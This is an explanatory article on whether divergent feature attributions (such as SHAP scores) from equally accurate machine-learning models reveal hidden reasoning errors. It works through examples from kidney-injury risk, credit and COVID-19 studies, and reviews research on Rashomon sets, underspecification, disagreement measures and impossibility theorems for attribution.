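# Whether disagreement between models' explanations reveals reasoning errors

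## What models' explanations are and how they can disagree

Feature attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these scores to justify decisions and to help staff review them. However, the scores are specific to one model, and another model that makes the same prediction for the same person can have quite different scores.

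Suppose two models estimate a hospital patient's risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and both put it at 80 percent. In the first model's attribution, the top feature is creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. In the second model's attribution, the top feature is age, with creatinine far behind. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) describes a dataset for this task with 321 features for each hospital admission, including laboratory values, vital signs, diagnosis codes and demographics.

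The difference between the two models' explanations may mean that one of them reasons badly. But the explanation method could also have produced the difference, or the data could support both ways of reaching the answer. Whether the models actually rely on different evidence is therefore a separate question from whether either is making a mistake by doing so.

### Computing an attribution

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the most widely discussed attribution method for tabular data. It divides a model's output among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

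SHAP needs a way to ask what the model would predict if it had only some of the features. Most models can't run with blanks, so the method keeps the patient's own values for a chosen subset $S$ of the features, fills in the rest from a set of reference cases, and averages the model's outputs. That average is $v(S)$. The reference cases are the background data; if there is only one, it is a baseline. With $d$ features in all, making up the set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

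$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the subset $S$. The fraction in front is a weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains it as the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added one at a time in random order. The score is therefore the average change in output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction for the patient and the average prediction for the background data.

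A toy model with two yes/no features, raised creatinine ($x_1$) and age over 70 ($x_2$), predicts a risk of $0.1+0.2x_1+0.1x_2+0.4x_1x_2$. The patient has both features, so the risk is 0.8. The baseline is a younger patient with normal creatinine, whose risk is 0.1. The features can be added to the baseline in two orders. If creatinine is added first, the risk goes from 0.1 to 0.3, a change of 0.2. If it is added after age, the risk goes from 0.2 to 0.8, a change of 0.6. Creatinine's score is the average of these changes, 0.4. The changes for age are 0.1 and 0.5, so its score is 0.3. The two scores add up to 0.7, the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline risk.

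Suppose the baseline is instead a younger patient whose creatinine is already raised, with a risk of 0.3. Creatinine is then the same for both patients, so its score is 0, and age accounts for the entire gap of 0.5. The model and the patient being explained have not changed. Sarpong and Commey make this point with an even simpler model, the product of two features. They hold that both explanations are valid relative to their baselines because they make different comparisons.

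The background data usually contain many cases, often about 100, and the scores average over them. If half the cases were like the first baseline and half like the second, creatinine would score 0.2 and age 0.4. Two analysts could therefore report different leading features for the same model and patient because one drew the background data from general admissions and the other from a kidney ward.

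Another choice is how to fill in the missing values. Drawing them without regard to the patient's known values can create combinations that no real patient has. The alternative is to draw only values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree in general only when the features are independent of each other, which clinical features rarely are.

Exact computation is also infeasible for most models. The formula sums over $2^{d-1}$ subsets for each of the $d$ features, and with 321 features the number of subsets has 97 digits. A special algorithm can compute exact scores for tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. For other models, SHAP samples subsets and background cases, so its scores contain some sampling noise.

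LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the features' scores. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes as each feature changes, either at the case itself or, in Integrated Gradients, averaged along a straight line from a baseline to the case.

### Three comparisons under one word

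"Disagreement" between explanations can mean any of three comparisons, and a result about one may not apply to the others. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) distinguish the comparisons by whether they hold fixed the model, the explanation method, or both.

Method disagreement occurs when two attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, give different explanations of the same model's prediction, such as a loan refusal. It is usually called the disagreement problem, after *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). Because only one model is involved, the difference can't come from two models reasoning differently.

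Rerun variation can occur with just one model and one explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that confidently refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the three most important features. A second run, on the same model and application, ranks three different features highest, namely savings, checking account status and credit history.

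Cross-model divergence occurs when one method explains the same case differently for two models, as happened with the kidney patient. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives a similar example from criminal justice, in which two models rate the same defendant as high-risk. SHAP ranks prior convictions first for the model built from decision trees, with 38 percent of the attribution, and age first for the logistic regression, with 42 percent.

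This last comparison is the one that could reveal bad reasoning, but it is hard to isolate. If an analyst runs SHAP once on each model, the difference between the results includes variation that would appear if SHAP were rerun on the same model. If the background data also differ, the two attributions are measured against different baselines. To tell how much of the difference comes from the models, the analyst needs to use the same background data for both and measure how much each model's attribution changes when SHAP is rerun.

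Inconsistent vocabulary makes this subject harder to follow, and "explanation multiplicity" is the most confusing term. Hwang and colleagues use it mainly for variation between reruns, although their formal definition also lets the model be retrained between runs. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, uses it for differences between equally good models. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses it for any situation where several explanations of one case look equally plausible. Müller and colleagues call cross-model divergence "solution diversity", *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls it "explanatory multiplicity", and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) calls it "decision-basis multiplicity". A reader who meets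 one of these terms in an abstract has to check what the experiment varied.

### Which models count as equally good

A divergence between a good model and a poor one is no puzzle. The interesting cases involve models of about the same accuracy, and the standard way to pick them out is the Rashomon set, a name that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman's use of Kurosawa's film in 2001. It contains every model of a given kind whose error lies within a small tolerance of the best one:

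$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon=\{M\in\mathcal{H}: L(M)\le L(M^*)+\epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the model class (linear models, for example, or tree ensembles), $L$ is the error, $M^*$ is the best model in the class and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Researchers choose the tolerance, and often apply the definition across several classes. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models from six families to predict Californian house prices and kept those with an error within 15 percent of the best. Sixteen passed, all from one family, gradient-boosted trees. Müller and colleagues kept neural networks whose accuracy was within 5 percent of the best, and on three of their four datasets nearly every network qualified. Ganesh and colleagues would let developers add criteria besides error, since developers rarely choose a model on error alone.

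Membership in the set depends on average error, so two members can still give different predictions for a particular patient. Müller and colleagues, like Apicella and colleagues, therefore compare attributions only on cases where both models choose the same label. Thackshanaramana is stricter, counting two models as equivalent only if they choose the same label for every case in the dataset.

Two models may both label a patient "high-risk" even though one puts the risk at 55 percent and the other at 95 percent. SHAP scores add up to the difference between a model's prediction and its background average. If that average is the same for both models, their scores must differ somewhat because their predictions do.

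### Measuring how far two attributions differ

In this example, the two kidney models from earlier each have five features, and the numbers are invented. Both models start from a background average of 20 percent and arrive at 80 percent, so each column adds up to 0.60.

| Feature | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | +0.30 | +0.11 |
| Blood pressure | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Age | +0.10 | +0.44 |
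| Hemoglobin | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Heart rate | +0.03 | +0.07 |

Ranked by absolute value, the first model's features are creatinine, blood pressure, age, hemoglobin, and heart rate. The second model's ranking is the same except that creatinine and age are swapped.

The simplest measures compare only the top $k$ features. Top-$k$ overlap is the number of features that the two lists share, divided by $k$. The Jaccard index divides the same number by the number of distinct features across both lists, so it penalizes a mismatch more heavily. Some papers report one minus this value, as a distance. Krishna and colleagues, who built their measures from interviews with data scientists, add stricter versions. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both. Signed rank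 agreement requires both conditions.

Correlations use the whole ranking. Spearman's correlation is $1-6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. Creatinine and age each move by two places, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the correlation is $1-48/120=0.6$. Kendall's correlation is calculated by subtracting the number of feature pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then dividing by the total number of pairs. Here, seven of the ten pairs are in the same order and three are in opposite orders, which gives $(7-3)/10=0.4$.

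| Measure | Result for the two models |
|---|---|
| Overlap, top 1 | 0 |
| Overlap, top 2 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard index, top 2 | 0.33 |
| Overlap and Jaccard index, top 3 | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement, top 3 | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement, top 3 | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement, top 3 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation, ranked by size | 0.60 |
| Spearman correlation, ranked by signed value | 0.20 |
| Kendall correlation, ranked by size | 0.40 |

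The same pair of attributions can show anything from perfect agreement to none, depending on the measure. The two Spearman rows lead to opposite conclusions under Thackshanaramana's threshold, which counts a divergence as substantial when the correlation falls below 0.5. The formal definition uses signed attribution scores, so the two kidney models disagree substantially. If the analyst had ranked the features by absolute size, which is also common, the models would have counted as agreeing.

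None of these measures is correct in general. A doctor who reads only the main reason for an alert cares about the top feature, and for that doctor the models disagree completely. Full-list correlations are a poor guide when there are hundreds of features, because they then mostly reflect the order of features that barely matter. Top-$k$ measures can change sharply with a small change in the scores when two features are nearly tied. In the second model, hemoglobin is only 0.01 behind creatinine, so a change of 0.02 would put it into the top three and reduce the overlap from 1 to 0.67.

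On real data, the amount of disagreement found can also depend on the measure. Müller and colleagues compared overlap measures with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two sets of scores, and the two kinds of measure gave very different results in nearly all cases. Hwang and colleagues used randomized attributions to set a threshold for each measure, then compared repeated runs of SHAP on a credit dataset. Distance flagged about 0 percent of the comparisons, whereas top-three Jaccard flagged between 10 and 65 percent, depending on the model and on how they sampled the background data. Reports of "high" or "low" disagreement are therefore hard to interpret unless they name the measure.

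### What a divergence might indicate

A model makes a hidden reasoning error when it relies on evidence that does not support its answer and its accuracy on familiar data does not reveal the problem. "Reasoning" here means only how the output depends on the inputs. When two models give the same answer for a patient but their attributions differ, a hidden reasoning error is one of four possible causes. These causes can occur together, and each calls for different evidence.

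The prediction may be wrong. Only the outcome can establish this, and in the kidney data the outcome comes from applying standard clinical criteria to the patient's creatinine measurements. But a single outcome is little evidence about a model that predicts probabilities, because even if its risk estimates are accurate, one in five patients at 80 percent risk will stay well. If divergent attributions are a sign of wrong predictions, then among patients on whom the models agree, those with divergent attributions must be misclassified more often than the rest. Checking this requires many patients with known outcomes. A wrong prediction isn't necessarily a reasoning error either, since good evidence is sometimes misleading.

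A model can make a correct prediction by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it. This is the central case of a hidden reasoning error. The kidney dataset may contain such a shortcut. It records each laboratory value as low, normal, high or unknown, and *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* points out that this coding reflects which tests doctors order as well as patients' physiology. If doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well, "unknown" will predict low risk. A model that relies on this pattern could do well in one hospital and fail in another that tests everybody.

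Showing that a feature is a shortcut requires two findings. The first is that the model depends on the feature, which researchers can test by changing the feature and watching the prediction. The second is that the feature's link with the outcome breaks down in a setting that matters, which requires data from another hospital or period, or at least solid medical knowledge. Attributions are evidence only about the first, so they don't show whether creatinine or age has the more stable link with kidney injury. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut themselves. Sarpong and Commey describe such a test for text classifiers, in which researchers insert known giveaway words into the training data, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top.

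The models may also be fine and an explanation unfaithful, meaning that it misreports what its model relies on. The usual check is to perturb the top-ranked feature and see whether the prediction changes more than it does for lower-ranked features. Spieker and colleagues extend this check to pairs of models with different top features. Each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. With SHAP, 76 percent of such pairs failed on the house-price data, and 66 percent failed on a dataset of wine ratings. Spieker and colleagues conclude that the explainer often causes the differences between explanations.

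That is serious evidence that the attributions were wrong, but not proof. A small nudge measures how sensitive the model is near the patient's current values, while SHAP measures the contribution relative to the background data, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the function $1-e^{-5x}$ as an example. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, all of it due to $x$, but the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034, so a nudge there would make the feature look almost irrelevant. Spieker and colleagues themselves treat a failed test as a reason to look closer, which seems right.

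Finally, there may be no fault. Age and creatinine may carry much of the same information, so that one model relies on age and the other on creatinine, with equal justification. This possibility is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires ruling out the others. Both attributions would have to be stable when SHAP runs again with the same kind of background data, and both would have to pass tests of faithfulness. Both models would also have to stay accurate on patients whose age and creatinine don't rise together, meaning older patients with normal creatinine and young patients with high creatinine. Such patients may be rare in the hospital's records, in which case the original test data cannot show whether both models are accurate on them.

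## The case that disagreement exposes faulty reasoning

Patients whose age and creatinine don't rise together are also the best reason to treat a divergence between explanations as a warning. When the two features rise together, a model that relies on age and a model that relies on creatinine make nearly the same predictions. They disagree about a healthy 80-year-old with normal creatinine, because only the age model labels that patient high risk. One of the two labels has to be wrong, and anyone who had compared the models' attributions could have expected such an error before the patient arrived.

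1. Two models are equally accurate on the available data but rely on different features. This is an empirical claim, which researchers have to establish for each pair of models.
2. Those features go together in the available data but will come apart in some of the cases that the models meet later. This is also empirical, and it concerns the future.
3. When the features come apart, the models will make different predictions. This mostly follows from what "rely on" means, but how often the difference is large enough to change a label is an empirical matter.
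4. When two models give the same case opposite labels, one of them is wrong. This is a matter of logic.
5. Attributions can show that the models rely on different features before anyone has labeled examples of the failures. This is empirical.

A divergence between attributions is therefore a warning that at least one model will make errors that its test accuracy doesn't reveal.

A simple count shows how much follows from opposite labels. Suppose two models give opposite labels to a share $d$ of new patients. Exactly one model is wrong about each of these patients, so the two error rates add up to at least $d$:

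$$e_1+e_2\ge d$$

If two models disagree on 20 percent of new patients, we can tell without knowing any outcomes that their average error rate is at least 10 percent. This calculation works only for yes/no labels. Risk estimates of 30 and 60 percent for the same patient can both be sound, because 30 percent of patients of that age may fall ill while 60 percent of patients with that creatinine level do.

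The argument is also about later cases. If two models label a patient high-risk, both are right or both are wrong, so differences in their attributions can't show that only one has misjudged that patient. At most, those differences are a sign that the models will make different predictions for another patient.

### Equal test scores, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, provide the main evidence that equally accurate models can behave differently on new data. A machine-learning pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. They call a pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Developers then can't use test accuracy to choose between these models, and something as arbitrary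 as a random seed can determine which one they get.

One of their illustrations is a textbook model of epidemics. In the first weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate the growth rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For instance, a transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.6 with two and a half days. Both versions fit the early counts about equally well, but at the peak about 30 percent of the population is infected in the first case and only about 6 percent in the second.

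The same problem arises when several features can substitute for one another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that score people's genetic risk. People tend to inherit neighboring genetic variants together, so one variant can often stand in for another, and each model used a different selection of these interchangeable variants. The models performed about equally well on British data, but their performance diverged on "non-British" data, and the rank correlation between a model's performance in the two groups was only 0.135. A developer who picked the best model on British data would have learned almost nothing about how it would perform on the other group. Fifteen models that predict acute kidney injury also matched on the ordinary test and diverged once the researchers shifted the timing of events and the lab orders in the records.

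This is good evidence that equally accurate models can behave differently, but weaker evidence that comparing their attributions would give a useful warning of failure. SHAP gives a score of zero to a variant that a model doesn't use, at least when it fills in missing values without regard to the known ones. Attributions would therefore differ between nearly every pair of the 1,000 genetic models, including pairs in which both models work well on the new population. An analyst would learn that the models differ, but not which of them will fail.

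D'Amour and colleagues exposed these differences with stress tests, which evaluate a model's predictions on cases chosen or altered to probe a particular weakness. Researchers must guess the weakness in advance and often collect labels for the new cases. A method that needed only attributions would avoid both steps.

### Using the range of explanations as a measure

Hinns, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *An Initial Study of Machine Learning Underspecification using Feature Attribution Explainable AI Algorithms*, tried to build such a method. They hypothesized that the range of SHAP explanations from equally accurate models identifies underspecification. They illustrate it with strings of five bits, each labeled positive or negative. In a dataset of eight strings, three rules each label every string correctly: positive if the second bit is 1, positive if the third bit is 1, and positive if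 the fifth bit is 1. After four more strings are added, only the second-bit rule is still correct for every string. Here is how the rules label one of the original strings and the four new ones.

| String | Correct label | Second-bit rule | Third-bit rule | Fifth-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 (original) | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 01001 | positive | positive | negative | positive |
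| 11100 | positive | positive | positive | negative |
| 00001 | negative | negative | negative | positive |
| 10111 | negative | negative | positive | positive |

On the original strings, the rules make identical predictions for different reasons, and the errors come later, as the argument implies. The last row fits the argument less well. The third-bit and fifth-bit rules both wrongly classify 10111 as positive, but rely on different bits. They differ in the same way on 01101, which both classify correctly, so the difference doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

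For larger datasets, Hinns and colleagues trained random forests, a type of tree ensemble, until they had 100 whose accuracy exceeded a threshold. For each forest they computed SHAP scores for every case in the dataset, added them up feature by feature, and ranked the features by their totals. They then calculated Kendall's correlation for each of the 4,950 pairs of forests and took the average:

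$$T=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tau_{ij}$$

Here $K$ is the number of forests and $\tau_{ij}$ is the correlation between the rankings from forests $i$ and $j$. Hinns and colleagues interpret a higher $T$ as a sign of less underspecification.

They ran the procedure on four datasets with yes/no labels, containing 9,623 strings, 1,461 houses, 4,178 abalones and 8,124 mushrooms. They trained the forests on samples of increasing size and repeated the experiment ten times. In all four datasets, the average correlation and the accuracy rose with sample size and eventually leveled off.

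For COVID-19, the forests had to predict whether the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, was at least 1 in a given UK region on a given day. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1. Hinns and colleagues estimated it for 12 regions by dividing each day's new infections by a weighted sum of earlier ones. The forests' inputs were infection numbers and how long restrictions such as school closures had been in force. The final dataset had 3,937 examples and 25 features. The researchers drew 11 random samples of between 100 and 3,500 examples and trained 100 forests on each. Agreement between explanations again rose with accuracy.

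None of this tests whether divergent explanations predict errors. The researchers measured the COVID-19 forests' accuracy on the remaining cases in the same dataset. Because the samples were random, a forest could have been trained on data from the day before or after a test day in the same region. For the other four datasets, the researchers measured accuracy on the whole dataset, including the training cases. The main result also has a simpler explanation. More data generally make forests both more accurate and more alike, so agreement and accuracy would rise together even if divergence had no bearing on errors.

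The rankings are also a doubtful summary of what a forest relies on. As Hinns and colleagues write the formula, each feature's total is the sum of its signed SHAP scores, so a feature that strongly raises some predictions and strongly lowers others can end up near zero. In a model that simply adds up its features' effects, every total would be exactly zero if the dataset being explained were also used as the SHAP background.

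Hinns (2022), in *Quantifying Underspecification in Machine Learning with Explainable AI*, avoids this problem by comparing explanations case by case. The underspecification index for each test case is the average similarity between the SHAP scores of every pair among 100 forests, and the index for a dataset is the average over its test cases. Hinns tried four measures of similarity, including Kendall's correlation and cosine similarity, which compares the relative sizes and the signs of the scores. The table gives the correlation between the index and accuracy as the training sample grew. Hinns hypothesized that all of these correlations would be positive.

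| Dataset | Number of features | Index with cosine similarity | Index with Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Adult income | 14 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 0.96 | −0.95 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.99 | −0.97 |

With Kendall's correlation, the forests seemed to agree less as they became more accurate on the two datasets with the most features. Hinns attributes this to rankings discarding magnitudes. The 2021 study also used Kendall's correlation, but found agreement rising on the mushroom data. So whether agreement rises or falls by this measure depends on whether the analyst adds up the scores before comparing them.

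The mushroom data also produced the best evidence for the method. Agreement measured by cosine similarity kept rising after accuracy had reached 100 percent, so the index detected differences between forests that test accuracy could not. It is unknown whether those differences would have led to errors on other mushrooms.

The COVID-19 data from November 2020 onward could have shown whether forests with divergent explanations went on to fail, but Hinns removed it. A more transmissible variant was spreading by then, vaccination began in December, and Hinns judged that the changed data would not represent underspecification fairly. The exclusion was reasonable for measuring how much models vary, but it also removed a real-world test of the models under changed conditions. Hinns also acknowledges that the index describes a pipeline and can't identify which of its models deserve trust.

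### Building a warning from several models

Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, use divergent explanations to choose models that will work together. They expect equally good models to behave alike only on data that resemble the training data, so disagreement after deployment should mean that the data have changed. Their Rashomon Ensemble is a group of models that combine their predictions, and they build it in seven steps:

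1. Train many models on random subsets of the features and keep those that perform about equally well.
2. Compute each model's SHAP explanation and measure how similar the explanations are.
3. Perturb the held-out test data, in their case by adding random noise.
4. Measure how far the models' predictions diverge on the perturbed data.
5. Sort the models into groups according to their explanations and these distances.
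6. Select models with contrasting explanations and divergent responses to the perturbed data.
7. Combine the selected models and treat the level of agreement between them as an estimate of risk in use.

Zuin and Veloso report improvements of more than 0.20 in AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. They say such gains occur when the Rashomon ratio is large, meaning that a large share of the sampled models is good enough to keep.

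The gains were much smaller on nine public datasets. The largest was on truck component failures, where the ensemble scored 0.911 and the best rival 0.888. The gain was 0.005 or less for heart disease and wine quality, and on four other datasets the ensemble tied with the best rival or trailed it slightly to moderately. It did worst on the two datasets with a ratio below 0.5 percent, where it trailed by 0.106 and 0.169. Zuin and Veloso attribute this to a shortage of contrasting explanations.

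Zuin and Veloso do report a gain above 0.20 in their work with a steel manufacturer. Their ensemble scored 0.839 at predicting surface defects in steel plates, against 0.62 for a single model that used every feature. That model is a weak baseline, however. The Rashomon ratio was also only 6 percent, whereas on the public datasets they report benefits at ratios between 8 and 50 percent, so their biggest gain doesn't fit their account of when gains occur.

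Explanations did help expose faults in some of the steel project's models. These models implied raising the carbon content so far that the plates would no longer count as duplex steel, which the company was trying to make. Metallurgists who reviewed the models recognized these conclusions as unrealistic and filtered them out. This nearly fits the argument, since accuracy alone had not ruled the models out. But the metallurgists needed their own knowledge of steel to see which conclusions were wrong.

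Their COVID-19 project shows a fault that comparisons between models could easily miss. The models detected the disease from blood counts, and specialists who discussed the patterns asked whether a model trained only on COVID-19 tests could distinguish COVID-19 from other respiratory infections. Such a model labeled 44 percent of patients with seasonal influenza in 2019 as positive for COVID-19. Adding other viruses to the training data reduced this to 10 percent. All models trained on the original data would have lacked examples of those viruses, so they could easily have made the same mistake and agreed with one another.

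Explanations help to choose the ensemble's members, but once the ensemble is in use, the warning sign is disagreement between the members' predictions. For example, a prediction backed by nine of ten members is more trustworthy than one backed by five. Zuin and Veloso tested this by training an ensemble to predict deaths among 453 COVID-19 patients at one Brazilian hospital, then applying it to 4,018 patients at another. Accuracy was close to 100 percent when the members agreed and fell toward chance as the vote approached an even split. The pattern was similar when an ensemble for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease moved from a geriatrics department to a neurology department.

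These results support the claim that equally good models make different predictions on new data and that errors are concentrated where their predictions differ. They don't show that differences in attributions would have located the same errors. Zuin and Veloso found some models with similar SHAP scores but contrasting predictions, and others with contrasting scores but similar predictions, and concluded that explanations were not enough on their own. This is a problem for Hinns and colleagues' core assumption that two models with the same explanation should count as the same.

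### From differences to errors

This view requires divergence between attributions to track errors, not merely differences between models. Suppose two models both label the same 1,000 patients high-risk, but their attributions diverge for 300 of them. If 60 of these 300 patients stay well, and so do 140 of the other 700, the label is wrong for 20 percent of each group. The models may really rely on different evidence, but the divergence doesn't help doctors find the errors. If the numbers are 105 and 95 instead, the error rates are 35 and 14 percent, and doctors have good reason to review the divergent cases first. A vote between the models could not have flagged these cases, because both models chose the same label for all 1,000 patients.

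A similar test applies to whole models. Among pairs of models with the same amount of training data and the same test accuracy, those with more divergent attributions should more often include a model that fails in a new hospital or a later year. Hinns's COVID-19 data would have allowed a version of this test, with forests trained on the months up to October 2020 and scored on later months.

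## The case that disagreement comes from the explanation method

Asking whether divergent attributions predict errors only makes sense if the divergence comes from the models. Computing an attribution requires choosing a method, a baseline or set of background cases, a number of samples and an output to explain, and each choice can change which feature ranks first. On this view, much of the measured disagreement reflects those choices and would appear even between explanations of a single model.

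Suppose a model calculates a patient's daily dose of a drug by multiplying the number of tablets, $x_1$, by the strength of each tablet in milligrams, $x_2$. The patient takes two 3 mg tablets, so the input is (2, 3) and the output is 6. Here are the Shapley values for two baselines.

| | Baseline (1, 1) | Baseline (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Output with only the patient's number of tablets | 2 | 4 |
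| Output with only the patient's tablet strength | 3 | 0 |
| Output with both | 6 | 6 |
| Score for number of tablets | (1 + 3)/2 = 2 | (4 + 6)/2 = 5 |
| Score for tablet strength | (2 + 4)/2 = 3 | (0 + 2)/2 = 1 |

Compared with someone who takes one 1 mg tablet, the patient gets a larger dose mainly because the tablets are stronger. Compared with someone who has 2 mg tablets but takes none, the patient gets a larger dose mainly because of the number of tablets. Both explanations are correct, and both describe the same model, which makes no mistakes. But an analyst who thought the two columns came from different models would see opposite rankings and might conclude that the models reason differently.

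### Disagreement between methods in practice

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting toward refusal and another showed it counting against it.

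To measure the disagreement, Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient is the slope of the model's output at the case being explained. SmoothGrad averages that slope over noisy copies of the case, and Gradient × Input multiplies the slope for each feature by the feature's value. The data included news articles, photographs and two tabular datasets, one covering 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each and the other 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. For the tabular datasets, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network.

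| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants, neural network | All 15 pairs of methods | Negative for multiple defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs |
| News articles | LIME with the other methods | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles | SHAP with the other methods | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Photographs, divided into regions | LIME with SHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

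Sampling noise can't explain most of this disagreement. The researchers took enough samples for the scores to stabilize, and for the defendants they computed SHAP over every subset of features.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Suppose a risk score is 0.05 times the number of prior convictions, plus 0.4 if the current charge is a felony, and a defendant has 12 prior convictions and a felony charge. The plain gradient ranks the charge first because its slope is 0.4, compared with 0.05 for prior convictions. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the defendant's value, which gives 0.6 for prior convictions and 0.4 for the charge, so it ranks prior convictions first.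 The rankings conflict even though the model's formula is fully known, because the gradient measures the effect of one more conviction and Gradient × Input measures the effect of all 12.

Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the neural network's predictions about defendants. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 67 percent of the time and Gradient × Input 7 percent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition.

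Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used measures such as faithfulness. The paper's figure of 86 percent without a principled approach therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. Relying on intuition is a particular problem when looking for hidden reasoning errors, because an accurate explanation of a model that uses a shortcut will look odd, and an analyst who prefers the more plausible explanation will discard it.

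All of this evidence comes from applying different methods to one model. It is a good reason not to compare one model's SHAP scores with another model's LIME scores, but it doesn't show that SHAP scores for two models differ only because of SHAP.

### What a SHAP score reveals about a model

Even with the same method and baseline, two models that respond the same way to small changes in a patient's data can have different SHAP scores. For example, three models might predict kidney injury from creatinine alone. The patient's creatinine is 2.0 and the baseline patient's is 1.0. With only one feature, each model's SHAP score is its predicted risk for the patient minus its predicted risk for the baseline patient.

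| Model | Risk at 1.0 | Risk at 2.0 | Risk around 2.0 | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | Flat | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | Rising steeply | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Flat | 0 |

A small rise in creatinine would change model B's prediction but not A's or C's, even though A has the same score as B and a different score from C.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general under four conditions:

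- The attribution method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the background average, as SHAP scores do.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function, its own value and its own background values.
- The feature can take any value in a range around the patient's value. The range is wider than the neighborhood that the analyst is asking about, and the background data put some probability on the part outside the neighborhood.
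- The model class is rich enough to combine the local behavior in question with any function made of two linear pieces outside the neighborhood.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions, and reasonably large neural networks meet the last. Now suppose an analyst uses the scores to decide whether a model is flat or rising near the patient's value. Specificity is the probability of correctly concluding that a flat model is flat, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly concluding that a rising model is rising, each taken for the worst case in the model class. Whatever rule the analyst uses,

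$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof constructs, for any local behavior and any score, a model with that behavior and that score.

The theorem's conditions limit its use with clinical data. It doesn't apply to linear models. Tree ensembles produce step functions, so they don't meet the last condition as written, although models A and C could both be decision trees. The kidney dataset's four codes for laboratory values are probably too coarse for the third condition. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features only if those features take more than a few values.

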